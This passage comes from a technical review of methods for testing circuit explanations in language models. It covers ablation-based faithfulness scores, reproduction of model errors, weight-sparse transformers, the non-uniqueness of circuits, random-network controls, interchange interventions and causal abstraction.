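Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B).

A researcher who chose by faithfulness would then keep the circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour less well.

Geng and colleagues blame what they call context distortion. During an ablation test, the parts of a circuit still compute, but on inputs they would not receive in the intact model. Suppose part C of a circuit activates when its total input exceeds 5.5. A head outside the circuit always adds 5, and the circuit adds 1 when the prompt repeats a name, so C activates only for repeated names. Zero ablation removes the 5, so C never activates and the circuit fails. A rival circuit without C, which relies on a cruder cue that is right 70% of the time, scores better because it does not depend on the 5. Resampling would keep the 5, because the head produces it on every prompt, and the first circuit would then score higher.

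Geng and colleagues studied the scores separately from any circuit-finding method by taking known circuits and swapping some of their parts for others from the same model. They did this for four tasks in ordinary language models, including IOI, and for ten InterpBench models with built-in circuits. On the greater-than task, faithfulness misranked 4.4% of the pairs of edited circuits under resample ablation and 53.4% under zero ablation. Choosing at random would misrank at most half. The errors under zero ablation were also large, with the better-scoring circuit's Q about 26 percentage points lower on average. But zero ablation did better than mean ablation in comparisons between the published IOI circuit and its edited versions, where the misranking rates were 3.9% and 33.9% respectively.

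Circuits found by automated methods have the same problem. Geng and colleagues ran four methods up to 30 times per task and compared the circuits each method produced. The table gives the misranking rate on the four language-model tasks, with the average loss in Q among misranked pairs in brackets.

| Method | Resample ablation | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching of edges | 15.9% (1.8 points) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
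| The same with integrated gradients | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| Removing edges one at a time (ACDC) | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Learning which edges to keep (Edge-SP) | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

The losses under resampling are small. Geng and colleagues ran each test prompt with three sets of replacement values, so on a task with one answer per prompt, a loss of 1 point means 3 answers out of 300. They set no minimum gap for these rates, so some of the misranked pairs may be ties separated by sampling noise. The evidence for serious misranking comes mostly from zero ablation. Among the misranked pairs of edited circuits on the language-model tasks, 65% had a loss of at least 5 points under zero ablation, compared with 12% under resampling.

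Geng and colleagues always measure Q with resample ablation, which limits its use as a yardstick. A high misranking rate for zero ablation therefore partly reflects disagreement between zero ablation and resampling, and someone who trusted zero ablation more could take the greater-than result as evidence against Q instead. In the resampling column, both scores use resample ablation and differ only in their prompts and in what they count, so the rates of 13.2 to 24.4% cannot be due to a difference between types of ablation. KL divergence covers the whole output distribution, while Q covers only the chosen answer. When two answers are nearly tied, a tiny change in the distribution can change which one is chosen.

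Geng and colleagues tested their explanation more directly on 100 pairs that differed by at least 0.5 points in Q and that faithfulness misranked on both sets of prompts. For each pair, they restored some of the connections outside the circuits to their values in the intact model on the same prompt, and left everything else outside the circuits ablated. They tried up to 50 random choices of connections per pair, and counted a success only if the same choice corrected the order on both sets of prompts. They succeeded with 96 pairs. In 60 cases it was enough to restore about 5% of the available groups of connections, typically those leading into a single node.

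These reversals included 49 of the 50 pairs misranked under resampling, so the ranking can depend on a few outside signals even when the replacement values come from real prompts. They are weaker evidence about how often context distortion causes misranking in general, because Geng and colleagues selected the pairs and allowed as many as 50 attempts on each. It would help to know how often the same search could reverse a correct ranking. The researchers also warn that the restored signals may give a circuit information it would not compute by itself, so they do not offer restoration as a better faithfulness score. They accept that a circuit with a perfect Q could still reach the model's answers by another mechanism.

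### Right answers where the model is wrong

On a task like IOI, Q can also be high for a circuit that explains none of the model's mistakes. GPT-2 small picks the wrong name in fewer than 1% of prompts, so a circuit that always picked the right name would match the model's answer more than 99% of the time. Zhang and colleagues therefore count the model's right and wrong answers separately, and treat an error as reproduced only if the circuit gives the same wrong answer.

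They generated 100,000 IOI prompts, on which the model made 884 errors, and tested four circuits on all the errors and on 10,000 of the prompts the model answered correctly. Wang and colleagues found one of the circuits by hand. The other three came from automated methods designed to match the model's whole output distribution, an objective that does not directly reward right answers. The table shows each circuit's agreement with the model under mean ablation. The last two columns cover only prompts matched for how close the model's decision was.

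| IOI circuit | Model right | Model wrong | Model right, matched | Model wrong, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% | 94.9% | 14.8% |
| ACDC | 97.3% | 11.8% | 91.1% | 11.3% |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 99.1% | 41.7% | 81.9% | 42.4% |
| Edge Pruning (average of three runs) | 98.3% | 11.4% | 93.0% | 11.1% |

Choosing between the two names at random would reproduce about half of the model's errors. The circuits reproduce fewer because they usually give the right name where the model gives the wrong one. The hand-found circuit still has a normalised faithfulness score of 0.96 here, which is excellent by the usual measure, even though it in effect describes how a slightly better model would do the task.

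The gap might arise because the model's errors are close calls, where a small disturbance is enough to change the answer. To control for this, Zhang and colleagues measured the margin between the model's two highest candidate logits on each prompt, then paired each error with a right answer whose margin was within 0.1 of the error's. Close calls account for part of the gap, especially for the circuit from integrated gradients, but a large gap remains for every IOI circuit (last two columns). It also remains under the two other types of ablation they tried, resampling and replacement with learned constants.

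On other tasks, close calls explain more of the gap between agreement on right answers and agreement on errors. For Llama 3.1 on the harder school science questions, a circuit with 2% of the edges agreed with the model on 80.0% of the questions that the model got right. Among the matched close calls, agreement fell to 46.7%, lower than the 54.9% on errors. For Gemma 2 on the easier science questions, however, gaps of 15 to 21 points remained after matching in circuits with 5 to 20% of the edges. Under mean ablation, the docstring circuit from integrated gradients reproduced errors slightly more often than right answers, at 69.4% and 65.6%. A gap can also be small because the circuit reproduces right answers poorly. For the hand-found docstring circuit, switching from mean ablation to resampling cut the gap from 41.3 points to 8.2, mainly because agreement on right answers fell from 77.1%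 to 47.2%.

Errors might also be too rare for a search method to take account of them, but that can't be the whole explanation. Gemma 2 gets 38.4% of the harder science questions wrong in the data from which Zhang and colleagues extracted its circuits, and the gap still persists at most circuit sizes. With 1% of the edges, agreement was 80.3% on right answers and 54.4% on errors. When they gave errors half of the total weight in the ACDC search on IOI, error reproduction rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on right answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

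They had more success by adding parts to the hand-found IOI circuit. They searched all 144 heads at 25 kinds of position in the sentence, favouring additions that reproduced the model's errors without losing many right answers. The search selected 63 nodes, each one head at one kind of position, which more than tripled the number of parts in the circuit. On 26,000 new prompts with 225 errors, error reproduction rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on right answers fell by 0.41 points to 98.93%. On another 5,200 prompts, agreement on right answers fell by 0.85 points, exceeding their limit of 0.5.

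Two controls make it unlikely that the extension just makes the circuit worse at the task. Random extensions with the same structure reproduced between 17% and 41% of the errors. Adding a fixed bonus to the logit of the subject's name, tuned to lose the same number of right answers, reproduced only 20%. The extended circuit reproduced 137 more of the model's errors but lost 106 right answers, a net gain of 31 prompts in 26,000, so a measure of overall agreement would barely change.

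Zhang and colleagues then traced what the original circuit was missing. In one example, the model wrongly continues "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to" with "Courtney". Some of the added heads read the object word, here "bone". When the researchers replaced what these heads read with the corresponding values for "snack", the extended circuit switched to the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they also held the outputs of the S-inhibition heads fixed, 68 of these corrections disappeared. The object word thus influences the heads that normally turn the name movers away from the subject, although nobody knows which property of the word matters. Feeding the altered S-inhibition signal to the name movers in the original circuit reproduced 120 of the 137 errors. The original heads could therefore make the model's mistakes, but mean ablation had removed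 the input that leads to them.

For the circuits in the table, then, there is evidence of sufficiency only when the model answers correctly. Reproducing the model's errors is a stricter test, but Zhang and colleagues describe it as necessary and not sufficient, because a circuit could reach the same wrong answer in a different way. The test also requires enough errors, so they could not apply it to the greater-than task, which the model always gets right. They traced errors in detail for only one circuit and one task.

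### Weight-sparse transformers

Circuits in ordinary models are hard to check partly because each neuron connects to thousands of others. To avoid this, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections to explain.

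Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. They then pruned the model for each task, using gradient descent to search for the smallest set of nodes that could reach a loss of 0.15 when every node outside the set was replaced with its average over the training data. That loss corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right continuation. At equal loss, circuits from sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits from ordinary models of similar ability. The string-closing circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another registers which type it is. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string.

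They tested whether the circuits were sufficient by ablating everything else, and the model still performed well. To test whether the circuits were necessary, they ablated only the circuit, and performance collapsed. They also interpreted three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each, and checked their descriptions of the nodes with activation patching.

The strongest evidence for the circuit comes from testing its predictions on the unpruned model. The model has to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list is inside another. If the circuit is accurate, the model detects opening brackets and averages that signal over the whole text. A very long list should then dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with only one bracket, and a stray opening bracket in an earlier comment should make it close a flat list with two. Both changes caused the predicted mistakes.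 This test goes beyond sufficiency because nothing in the model is ablated when it makes them. But long lists also caused the mistake in ordinary models of similar ability, so that result is not specific to one circuit.

Gao and colleagues write in their abstract that they validate their circuits "with considerable rigor", but in the appendix they say that the circuits do not fully meet the standard of causal scrubbing, a stricter test than mean ablation. First, if an explanation treats two values of a node as equivalent, swapping them should not change the result. Second, if it treats a node as irrelevant, replacing the node's value with any value it takes in training, not just the average, should not change the result either. Some of their circuits met the first requirement but many did not, and in early experiments the second was much harder to meet than mean ablation. They still thought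 mean ablation was unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is, because unnatural activations should hurt performance far more often than they help.

Jacob Drori's *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* gives reasons to doubt this. Working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, Drori trained two-layer sparse models on simple stories and largely reproduced the main result, finding smaller circuits that looked easy to interpret. One task was to continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he", and the same sentence about Mia with "she". Drori then replaced the right answers with nonsense, using "is" for male names and "when" for female names. Pruning found a circuit that did this with over 95% accuracy using about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the sensible version.

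There is no reason to expect the intact model to continue sentences in this way, so pruning must have created the behaviour. Suppose, as an invented example, that one node raises the logit of "is" by 3 after a male name and another lowers it by 3, so that they cancel out in the intact model. If pruning removes only the second node, the remaining circuit strongly favours "is". Pruning searches a huge number of combinations of ablations for the ones that improve performance, so it can find them even if Gao and colleagues are right that most ablations hurt performance.

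Drori also found that some parts behaved differently before and after pruning. One attention head attended strongly to the name in the intact model but equally to every word in the pruned circuit, which still worked because the remaining nodes responded almost only to names. A node in another circuit had negative activations on female names after pruning, but positive activations on male names in the intact model. A report that described these parts based on the pruned circuits would be wrong about the model, even though the circuits pass the sufficiency test.

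The clearest failure came from a simplified version of IOI, with sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". Drori pruned using only prompts in which the two people had opposite genders. On these prompts, a circuit can succeed either by matching the pronoun to the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The two rules differ only when both people have the same gender. The intact model was right 81% of the time on same-gender prompts, so it could not have been relying on the opposite-gender rule. Drori repeated the pruning from 100 random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss, so all 77 circuits were sufficient on the prompts used for pruning. Yet many of them gave the right pronoun almost no probability on same-gender prompts, which means they had the wrong rule.

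Layer normalisation, which rescales the model's activations to a standard size, may be part of the cause. A pruned circuit has smaller activations, so layer normalisation amplifies them, and a few weak signals can then determine the answer. When Drori fixed the rescaling at the intact model's values, pruned circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. These circuits did better on same-gender prompts in one model but worse in another.

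These results do not carry over directly to the circuits that Gao and colleagues published, because Drori used different models and tasks and a different ablation method. Drori chose zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits, but says mean ablation might have given more faithful ones, with around 100 more nodes for the task of matching a pronoun to a name. Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, and that the results provide little evidence about whether sparse training is worthwhile. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* also uses sparse training, but tests whether individual weights can be understood across the full training data rather than on a single task.

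In the comments on Drori's post, someone who appears to belong to Gao and colleagues' team called the evidence that nodes change their behaviour "very crisp". They did not dispute the main findings, but were surprised that zero ablation gave smaller circuits, because their own experiments had generally shown the opposite. Another commenter had seen similar problems with other kinds of circuit, and argued that anyone who ablates enough nodes in a large network can get almost any result from the few that remain. This commenter suggested letting an adversary ablate whichever combination of nodes outside the circuit does the most damage, so that a circuit that depends on a lucky cancellation would fail. An unrestricted adversary could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise, so the commenter's team makes it choose one combination for a whole batch of prompts.

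## Would many different explanations pass the same tests?

A test that never misranked two circuits could still give many of them the same score. If several incompatible explanations pass the same test, passing it cannot show which one is true. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data would determine its value. By analogy, an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the chosen criteria.

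Different circuits can compute the same function. XOR, for example, outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, x and y, is 1. One circuit for it computes "x or y" and "x and y", then outputs 1 if the first is true and the second is false. Another computes "x but not y" and "y but not x", then outputs 1 if either is true.

| x | y | x or y | x and y | x but not y | y but not x | Output of both circuits |
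|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two circuits produce the same output for every possible input, so a test that compares only outputs cannot distinguish them. But their intermediate steps differ, so a report describing the first circuit would be wrong about a network that uses the second.

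### Networks small enough to search exhaustively

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained tiny networks on functions like XOR so that they could check every candidate explanation. They count two explanations of the same behaviour as incompatible if the explanations describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

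Their main example is an XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They first ran every possible circuit as a network on its own, and 85 got every answer right. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. The same neuron can often be read in more than one way. For example, if a neuron's activation equals the number of inputs that are 1, it computes "x or y" when the cutoff between "false" and "true" is 0.5, and "x and y" when the cutoff is 1.5. The circuits had an average of about 536 consistent readings each, which makes more than 45,000 explanations in total.

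They also searched in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that might carry out the steps. This test was stricter because each interchange intervention had to change the output exactly as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match their steps to neurons.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. These counts probably include many near-duplicates, because two circuits that differ by a single connection count as two.

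Tiny networks trained on one task may also exaggerate the problem. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions. Language models perform far more than four tasks. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

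### Different circuits for the same task in GPT-2

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, so Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for circuits in GPT-2 small that do the same task with different parts. They used gradient descent to choose a small set of edges that can do the task when every other edge is set to zero. They then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing edges from earlier circuits.

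For IOI, this produced one circuit with 1,158 edges and another with 1,289. Both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every test prompt, yet they had only 96 edges in common. Two random circuits of those sizes would share about 46. On other tasks, most of them about grammar, the two circuits shared 5% to 11% of their combined edges. Searches without the penalty also found circuits that overlapped little. The circuits from twenty such searches on IOI, each from a different random start, had only 20 edges in common, compared with 11 for twenty searches with the penalty.

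On their own, however, those 11 edges get over 90% of the prompts right, so the twenty circuits may be a small common core with different additions. Chen and colleagues reduced the core to three edges, which still reach 86.7%. They argue that none of the three is indispensable, because the full model stays above 99% accuracy when any one of them is removed. But removing any two lowers its accuracy to about 31%. When they excluded all three edges from the search, they found no circuit with over 80% accuracy on the full IOI task, though they did find working circuits after splitting the prompts by the order of the names. The case against a common core for IOI is therefore weaker than the low overlap suggests.

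The three-edge circuit may also work quite differently from the model. It runs from the embeddings through the first MLP layer to a single attention head, which Wang and colleagues had classed as a negative name mover because it lowers the logits of the names it attends to. The circuit leaves out the edges that determine where this head attends, so the head presumably attends to every word about equally. It would then lower the logit of "John" twice and that of "Mary" once, leaving "Mary" with the higher logit. If that is right, the circuit solves the task by counting names, without the signals that normally direct the name movers' attention.

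Chen and colleagues say that their alternative circuits are already active when the model runs normally, unlike backup heads, which take over only after an ablation. Their main test can't establish this, because it sets everything outside the circuit to zero. Jacob Drori's experiments with nonsense pronouns showed that this kind of search can create behaviour that the intact model lacks, so the model may not have twenty mechanisms even if a search finds twenty working circuits.

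The number of alternatives also depends on how strict the search criterion is. Chen and colleagues used a different method, Edge Pruning, to find IOI circuits. Pairs of circuits shared as little as 6% of their edges when they only had to get the task right, but at least 34% when they had to match the model's whole output distribution.

### One mechanism behind many circuits

Circuits with different edges might still carry out the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task. The model receives a sequence such as "A B C D", then some unrelated words, then "A B C", and has to continue with "D". The letters stand for random words drawn from one of four frequency bands or from a mixture of all four. The researchers ran the ACDC search three times for each of these five conditions in five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

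In the largest model, most of the difference between the circuits for rare and common words came from noise in the search. Two circuits from different frequency bands shared 37% of their combined edges on average, while two from the same band shared only 39%.

To test whether the remaining difference mattered, the researchers took the edges found in only one condition and added them to the edges found in all five. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 points on the words the extra edges came from and by 73 points on the others. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by 1 point. So the extra edges help with copying in general. In all but the smallest model, edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

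These tests can detect a real difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, copying from the prompt or answering from a memorised table, depending on a cue at the start of the prompt. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different parts, and edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. This makes a single shared mechanism the best explanation of the copying results, although there was little reason to expect separate mechanisms for rare and common words. These results don't show whether a language model also contains several independent routes to the same answer.

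How researchers run the ablation determines whether they can see such differences between circuits. Suppose a circuit includes one edge from head H to a later head but leaves out H's edges to 50 other parts. In edge-level evaluation, the included edge carries H's normal output, and the other 50 carry corrupted values. In source-level evaluation, all 51 edges carry the normal output because H belongs to the circuit, so the circuit's score includes the contribution of the 50 edges it leaves out.

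Bayat Makou and colleagues compared edge-level and source-level evaluation on the edges found in all five conditions. In the largest model, accuracy was about 12% at edge level and 97% at source level. The gap was smallest in the smallest model, at 22 points. Source-level evaluation can still be appropriate for claims only about which heads matter. Claims about specific connections need the edge-level test, because a set of edges that mostly fails the task can look almost complete under source-level evaluation.

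### One circuit for several mechanisms

The reverse problem also occurs, where one circuit combines several mechanisms. Most automated searches average each edge's importance over all the prompts and return a single circuit, even if the model handles some prompts differently from others. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) tested this with a dataset that deliberately mixed addition with entity binding, a task where the model reads which object is in which box and then completes a sentence like "Box D contains the". The table shows the faithfulness scores of circuits with 5% of the edges in Llama 3.1 8B.

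| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The two specialised circuits fail on each other's task, so the model seems to use a different mechanism for each. Yet the mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as the circuit specialised for that task. About 98% of the mixed circuit's edges also appear in at least one specialised circuit. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit's scores would have no reason to suspect that it combines two mechanisms.

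This can also happen within what researchers treat as a single task. Rai and colleagues made 32 variants of four tasks, such as IOI with three people instead of two, and tested whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another. They compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. Both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one in 86, and neither in 7. In Qwen 2.5, the circuit for questions about the first object in the list scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

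They propose grouping the prompts by which edges matter for each one, then finding a circuit for each group. In the 7 pairs where neither circuit transferred, most prompts from the two variants ended up in different groups. The resulting circuits showed a clear split between the variants in 4 of these pairs, while circuits from random groups did so in 2. For the other pairs, the sorting was not consistently better than random grouping, so the groups are best treated as hypotheses to test.

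A report could also pass a necessity test while naming the circuit for the wrong task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us*, Li and Subramani (2026) found circuits for six tasks in five models, then measured how much ablating each circuit hurt every task. For circuits made of attention heads and MLP layers, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more, on average, than ablating another task's circuit. These circuits consist largely of the same MLP layers, which many tasks need.

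Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their task, with a gap of 29.4 points, but they varied from one prompt to the next within a task. Li and Subramani first found a circuit for each prompt, then kept the parts that appeared for at least half of a task's prompts. These recurring parts typically made up 88.6% of a single prompt's circuit in circuits of heads and layers, but only 3.9% in neuron circuits.

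The search method affected which parts ended up in a circuit more than the task did. Head-and-layer circuits that two methods found for the same task shared 23% of their combined parts on average, while those that a single method found for two different tasks shared 56%.

### Random networks as a control

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analysis methods appeared to show brain activity that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because they made many comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem. Researchers have used several methods, including circuit searches, to obtain plausible explanations of networks with random weights, even though such networks contain no learned mechanisms.

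The paper's experiments use probes, which are simple models trained to read a property from a network's activations. One set of probes classified film reviews as positive or negative, using activations either from the older language model BERT or from 100 copies of BERT with random weights. At every layer, the probe on the trained model did much better than guessing but not significantly better than the probes on the random copies. A random network still passes along information about which words are in the review, and a probe can learn to use that information.

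Other findings held up in the comparison. BERT's middle layers did better than the random copies at identifying parts of speech. In Pythia-160M, probes could estimate the latitude and longitude of named places fairly well from the embeddings alone, but they did clearly better on the trained model's final layers than on copies with the same embeddings and random layers. The control thus separates what the later layers have learned from what was already in the embeddings.

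The same control works for a circuit report. The researcher runs the whole search on randomised copies of the model and compares the best score from each copy with the original circuit's score. If none of 20 copies scores as well as the original, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. Other controls test narrower rival hypotheses. For instance, randomising a single layer tests whether a finding depends on what that layer learned.

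Even if a circuit beats random networks, many other circuits might too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also asks researchers to name the rival explanations that their evidence leaves open, and to state how much the result varies with the random seed, the data and the choices made in the analysis. It exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses. If several circuits fit equally well, the report should describe the whole set. A practical first step, recommended by Bayat Makou and colleagues, is to run the search at least three times and keep the edges that most runs select.

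### When the alternatives make different predictions

One reply is that incompatible explanations are harmless if they all make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously, pointing out that physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but give identical predictions. Similarly, someone who only wants to forecast a model's answers on familiar prompts could use any circuit that reproduces them.

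This defence holds only for predictions on which the explanations agree. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example with the same either-or wiring as the email network that looks for "invoice". Parts A and B both copy the input X, and the network outputs 1 if either part is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces every output, and so does a circuit with only B. The two are equally simple, so a preference for simpler explanations can't decide between them.

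Suppose a researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0. The network outputs 1. The A circuit predicts this, but the B circuit predicts 0. If the researcher sets B to 1 instead, the A circuit is wrong. Only the circuit with both parts is right in both experiments. Without these experiments, the researcher could accurately report only that either part is enough to produce the output.

The disagreement matters to anyone who wants to change the model. An engineer who trusts the A circuit would ablate A to stop the behaviour and see no change. Circuits that behave the same way on the test prompts can behave differently on new ones, as Drori's pronoun circuits did when both people had the same gender.

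More tests can only shrink the set of explanations that fit perfectly, but they may not reduce it to one. In the XOR network, 159 ways of matching algorithms to neurons passed every interchange intervention test. The number that pass depends on what kinds of mapping researchers allow. The A and B example is easy because the researcher knows which parts to set. In a language model, a redundant part may be active only in certain contexts, so researchers do not know in advance which intervention would distinguish two explanations.

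## How are claims about what each part computes tested?

Ablation can show that a part matters for a behaviour, but not what the part computes. In the email network, ablation failed to distinguish an "invoice" detector from a detector of any word beginning with "inv". To test a claim about function, researchers write it as an algorithm with named intermediate values. They use the algorithm to predict whether and how the output should change when they replace particular activations, then make those replacements in the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, lists interchange interventions and causal scrubbing as two popular ways of doing this.

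### Swapping an intermediate value

Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* introduces interchange interventions with a small network that adds three numbers correctly. The hypothesis is that the network first adds the first two numbers to get an intermediate sum, S, and then adds the third. The researcher thinks that a hidden neuron called L3 holds S. The test has four steps:

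1. Run the algorithm and the network on [1, 3, 5]. In the algorithm, S is 4 and the output is 9.
2. Run both on [4, 5, 6]. Here S is 9 and the output is 15. Record the network's activation at L3.
3. In the algorithm, return to [1, 3, 5] but set S to 9. The output becomes 9 + 5 = 14, which is the prediction.
4. Run the network on [1, 3, 5] again, but overwrite L3 with the recorded activation. An output of 14 supports the hypothesis.

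The number 14 is not the right answer for either input, so the network would be unlikely to produce it if L3 held something else. But one swap can't distinguish between all the rival hypotheses. The table shows what each predicts for swaps into [1, 3, 5] from two different inputs.

| What L3 holds | Output after a swap from [4, 5, 6] | Output after a swap from [2, 7, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the first two numbers | 14 | 14 |
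| First number only | 12 | 10 |
| Sum of the last two numbers | 12 | 9 |
| Sum of all three numbers | 15 | 10 |
| Nothing relevant | 9 | 9 |

Researchers therefore repeat the test on many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. This figure depends on the choice of pairs. For example, the inputs [1, 3, 5] and [2, 2, 6] both have an S of 4, so a swap between them should not change the output, and even a neuron with no role would pass the test.

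A network can also answer every ordinary question correctly and still have low interchange intervention accuracy. In that case, either the network uses a different algorithm from the proposed one, or the researcher has looked for the intermediate value in the wrong place.

### Causal abstraction

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, give a general theory of such tests. They want to rule out "just-so" stories, which are explanations that have no connection to the model's internal workings. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the two agree under matched interventions. The definition has three ingredients:

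- a high-level algorithm, made up of variables and rules for computing each one from the others
- a mapping that assigns each variable its own set of activations and translates their values into values of the variable
- agreement between the network and the algorithm whenever researchers set a variable in the algorithm and the matching activations in the network

The last condition is τ(Run(N, i)) = Run(A, ω(i)), where N is the network, A is the algorithm, i is an intervention on the network, and ω(i) is the matching intervention on the algorithm. The function τ translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. Running the altered network and translating the result must give the same values as running the altered algorithm.

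Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, work through an example with a network they built by hand. It receives two pairs of symbols and answers "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. The algorithm has one variable for whether the first pair matches and another for whether the second does. In the network, one neuron computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) and another computes max(0, x₂ − x₁), where x₁ and x₂ are the first pair. Both neurons are 0 if the pair matches, and otherwise exactly one is positive. Neither neuron alone is enough to tell whether the pair matches, so the mapping uses both, translating equal activations as "match" and unequal ones as "no match".

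Each variable must have its own activations. Otherwise, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains, a network and an algorithm can agree under every matched intervention even when it is unclear where in the network each variable is.

In trained networks, variables tend to be spread over overlapping sets of neurons. Researchers therefore often rotate the activations, which means describing the same list of numbers along new axes, and then assign the new axes to variables. Distributed alignment search learns the rotation by gradient descent. It adjusts the axes until swapping values along them between two inputs produces the outputs that the hypothesised algorithm predicts. Researchers then measure the accuracy on new pairs of inputs.

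Real networks seldom match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers use interchange intervention accuracy to measure how close the match is. This measure can miss serious faults because it checks only final outputs, so intermediate values can be wrong without affecting the score. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) compared over thirty measures on systems with known explanations, including simulated gases, circuits and a Tracr transformer. It also included six small test cases in which a valid explanation becomes subtly invalid. Interchange intervention accuracy detected the problem in two of them.

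Two of the faults showed up only when the researchers also intervened on parts the explanation had left out. Their own measure, which includes these interventions, detected all six. Because they built these cases to be hard to detect, the result shows what the usual test can miss, but it doesn't show how often explanations of language models have such faults.

Rare errors also take many swaps to detect. If an explanation is wrong on 1% of inputs, a researcher needs about 300 random swaps for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Méloux and colleagues confirmed in Tracr models that the number needed depends mainly on how rare the error is, not on the size of the network.

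### Months and numbers in Llama 3.1

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used interchange interventions to find out how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions like "What month is six months after August?" The model represents the months in a circle, so it might count around the circle to reach February. It might instead add 6 and 8 to get 14, then convert 14 into February. Both algorithms give the same answers.

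They first used distributed alignment search to find where the model combines the two inputs. For example, they took the starting month from "six months after October", inserted it into "two months after April", and predicted that the model would answer "December". Just before the MLP in layer 18, these swaps were over 95% accurate. Just after it, accuracy for the starting month fell by about 80 points, while swaps of the answer itself worked almost perfectly. The pattern was similar for weekdays, hours and ordinary addition.

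These swaps show where the calculation happens, but not which algorithm the model uses. To test that, Feucht and colleagues moved activations between tasks, such as inserting the intermediate result for "six months after August" into an ordinary addition prompt. August is month 8, so the predicted sum is 14. If the model had counted around a circle instead of adding, there would be no 14 to transfer. In over 60% of such swaps, the model output the predicted sum, although this figure includes answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. Month questions with sums of 3 and 15 both have the answer "March", but they produced different numbers after the swap.

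In the opposite direction, inserting the result of "6+8=" into a month question made the model answer "February". These swaps succeeded at least 40% of the time on each of the three calendar and clock tasks. For months, they succeeded about as often as the model answers correctly without intervention. When Feucht and colleagues took activations from month questions that the model gets wrong, such as "twenty months after October", and inserted them into an addition prompt, the model gave the correct sum 63% of the time. So the model often adds correctly and then fails to convert the sum into a month.

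Distributed alignment search learned its axes on each task separately, so its training did not reward success on swaps between tasks. The results are therefore much stronger evidence than high accuracy on a single task, though other mechanisms remain possible because some swaps failed.

### Causal scrubbing

An interchange intervention usually changes an intermediate value and checks for a predicted change in the output. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* instead makes every replacement that should leave the behaviour unchanged if the hypothesis is true.

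Suppose a network receives three numbers and has to decide whether the first or second is above 3. According to the hypothesis, part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and part D combines their results. Part C and the third number play no role. The test then works backwards from the output:

1. Choose a random reference input, such as (5, 6, 7). D should have the value "true".
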